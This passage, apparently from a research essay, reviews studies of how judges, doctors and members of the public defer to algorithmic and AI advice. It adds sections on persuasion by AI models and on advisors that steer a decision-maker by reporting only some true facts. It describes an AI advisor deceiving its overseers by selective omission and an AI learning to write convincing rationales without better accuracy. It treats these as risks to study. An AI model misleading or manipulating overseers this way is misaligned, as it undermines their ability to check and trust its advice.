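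Judges can agree with an algorithm most of the time without being much influenced by it. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges given a widely used pretrial risk tool followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomized trial of the same tool, which found that giving it to judges had little overall effect on their decisions.

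Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. Deferring more would have improved these decisions. It would be harmful, however, if the algorithm had been built to serve somebody else's aims, so how much to defer depends on how well the overseer can check the advisor's motives and record.

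People and algorithms can make better decisions together when the algorithm gives advice mainly where people need it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) tested this in an online hiring game. Recommendations designed to complement what participants already knew led to better decisions than recommendations based on the algorithm's best prediction. Participants who received the complementary recommendations also outperformed the algorithm alone and people alone.

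### Do probabilities and explanations help?

A probability might make people more cautious than a single recommendation, and an explanation might help them spot mistakes. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas with 257 medical students. Each student chose among five medications in 15 cases, with help from an AI that was right about 73 percent of the time. The AI gave either one recommendation or its top two choices with probabilities, and it either explained its reasoning or did not. The table shows the average probability that students assigned to the correct medication after seeing the advice.

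| What students saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| One recommendation, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two options with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two options with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Explanations made students follow the AI more in both situations. They helped on average because the AI was usually right. They did the most harm to students who had the correct answer before the AI gave them a wrong one. Those students ended up giving the correct medication a 35.7 percent probability when the AI offered no explanation, and 21.3 percent when it did.

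Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing probabilities made explanations of wrong advice more harmful, because these explanations lowered performance by 6.6 points when students saw probabilities and by only 3.1 when they saw a single recommendation. That difference is small relative to the statistical uncertainty. In the same table, whenever the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities did better than those who saw a single recommendation, with or without an explanation. This may be partly because the AI's second choice was sometimes correct.

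*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations modestly improved people's use of AI advice overall, but their effects on adherence to correct and incorrect advice did not differ significantly.

Reports about causes can also mislead people. A medical diagnosis resembles a driver estimate because it names a cause and leaves the treatment open. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles. An AI diagnosis shown with only a confidence level raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points when the diagnosis was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. Adding an explanation from a language model increased the gain to 13.4 points and the loss to 21.1 points.

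Wrong AI diagnoses had almost no effect on the 153 primary care doctors in the same study, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise. But the doctors had a much harder task, and only 11.5 percent of their diagnoses were right before they saw the AI's answer, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy by much. A comparison with medical students is better evidence for the role of expertise, because the students did the same task and relied on the AI more. Even the doctors seemed to defer more to the AI when they saw its answer and explanation before giving their own answer. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes a possible remedy, which is to make users commit to a diagnosis before the AI suggests alternatives.

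Readers of forecasts have similar trouble judging explanations. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared people's ratings of 5,190 written rationales from forecasting tournaments with the accuracy of the forecasts. Readers favored many of the features associated with accuracy, but gave them the wrong weights. A rationale's length and features also predicted its ratings much better than they predicted the forecast's accuracy. An AI trained to please such readers could learn to write convincing rationales without forecasting any better.

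None of these experiments compares a driver estimate, an outcome forecast and a recommended setting for the same decision. The hotline flag and the Kentucky score were closer to forecasts than to reports about causes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI advice, suggests that future research compare the phrase "more likely" with an explicit recommendation and a calibrated probability.

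### Misleading with true statements

An advisor can also mislead by choosing which true statements to make. Suppose the driver of 5 in the running example has three parts: energy costs add 3 points, wages add 3, and weak foreign demand subtracts 1. An advisor who wants lower inflation can report the first two and omit the third. The bank then estimates the driver at 6, sets its rate at 8 instead of 6, and ends up with inflation of 1. Anyone who checks the two reported figures will find them correct.

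An advisor who had to report a single total would have to state a false number to get the same result. A list of causes is therefore easier to use for this kind of steering than a forecast, a recommended setting or an estimate of the whole driver. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, similarly argues that systems that only describe a situation are not neutral, because their descriptions can still favor certain goals and values.

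The bank can protect itself from an advisor that withholds facts if it knows which facts the advisor has. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom with the theory of advisors who can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Suppose the bank knows that its advisor has a verifiable figure for foreign demand, somewhere between minus 1 and plus 1. An advisor that wants a high rate would report plus 1. It would also report plus 0.5, because silence would suggest a lower figure. The same reasoning applies to every figure above minus 1, so the bank should treat silence as minus 1. This fails if the bank doesn't know that the figure exists, which is likely when the advisor is an AI that has read far more than anyone at the bank. A second advisor with the opposite bias would have a reason to mention foreign demand.

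One-sided advice can affect decisions even when nobody intends it to. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly gave patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The chatbot routinely warned against medications, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings. The researchers say this is consistent with safeguards that AI developers adopt to avoid liability. The chatbot's advice led doctors who had never consulted it to prescribe less and test more, particularly if they were receptive to patients' views. Some of these changes may have been good medicine.

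### How persuasive are current models?

An AI that can hold a conversation has more ways to influence an overseer than one that only reports a number. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of the four experiments, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy issue, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.

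The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a conversation on an unrelated topic, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, where participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether participants thought a persuader had lied or made things up was also almost unrelated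 to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

We can't infer from these results how far an AI could sway a central banker. The participants were online volunteers who had little at stake and usually talked to a stranger for about 14 minutes. Officials have staff who can check claims, colleagues who may disagree, and often years of experience with the subject. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, so the experiments didn't measure how often an AI advisor would try to do so unprompted.

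Some differences could make officials easier to influence. They may consult the same AI every day, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect. They may also act on its advice sooner. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect of a single conversation with the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about public opinion, but less so about a committee that sets the interest rate within hours of reading its advisor's report.
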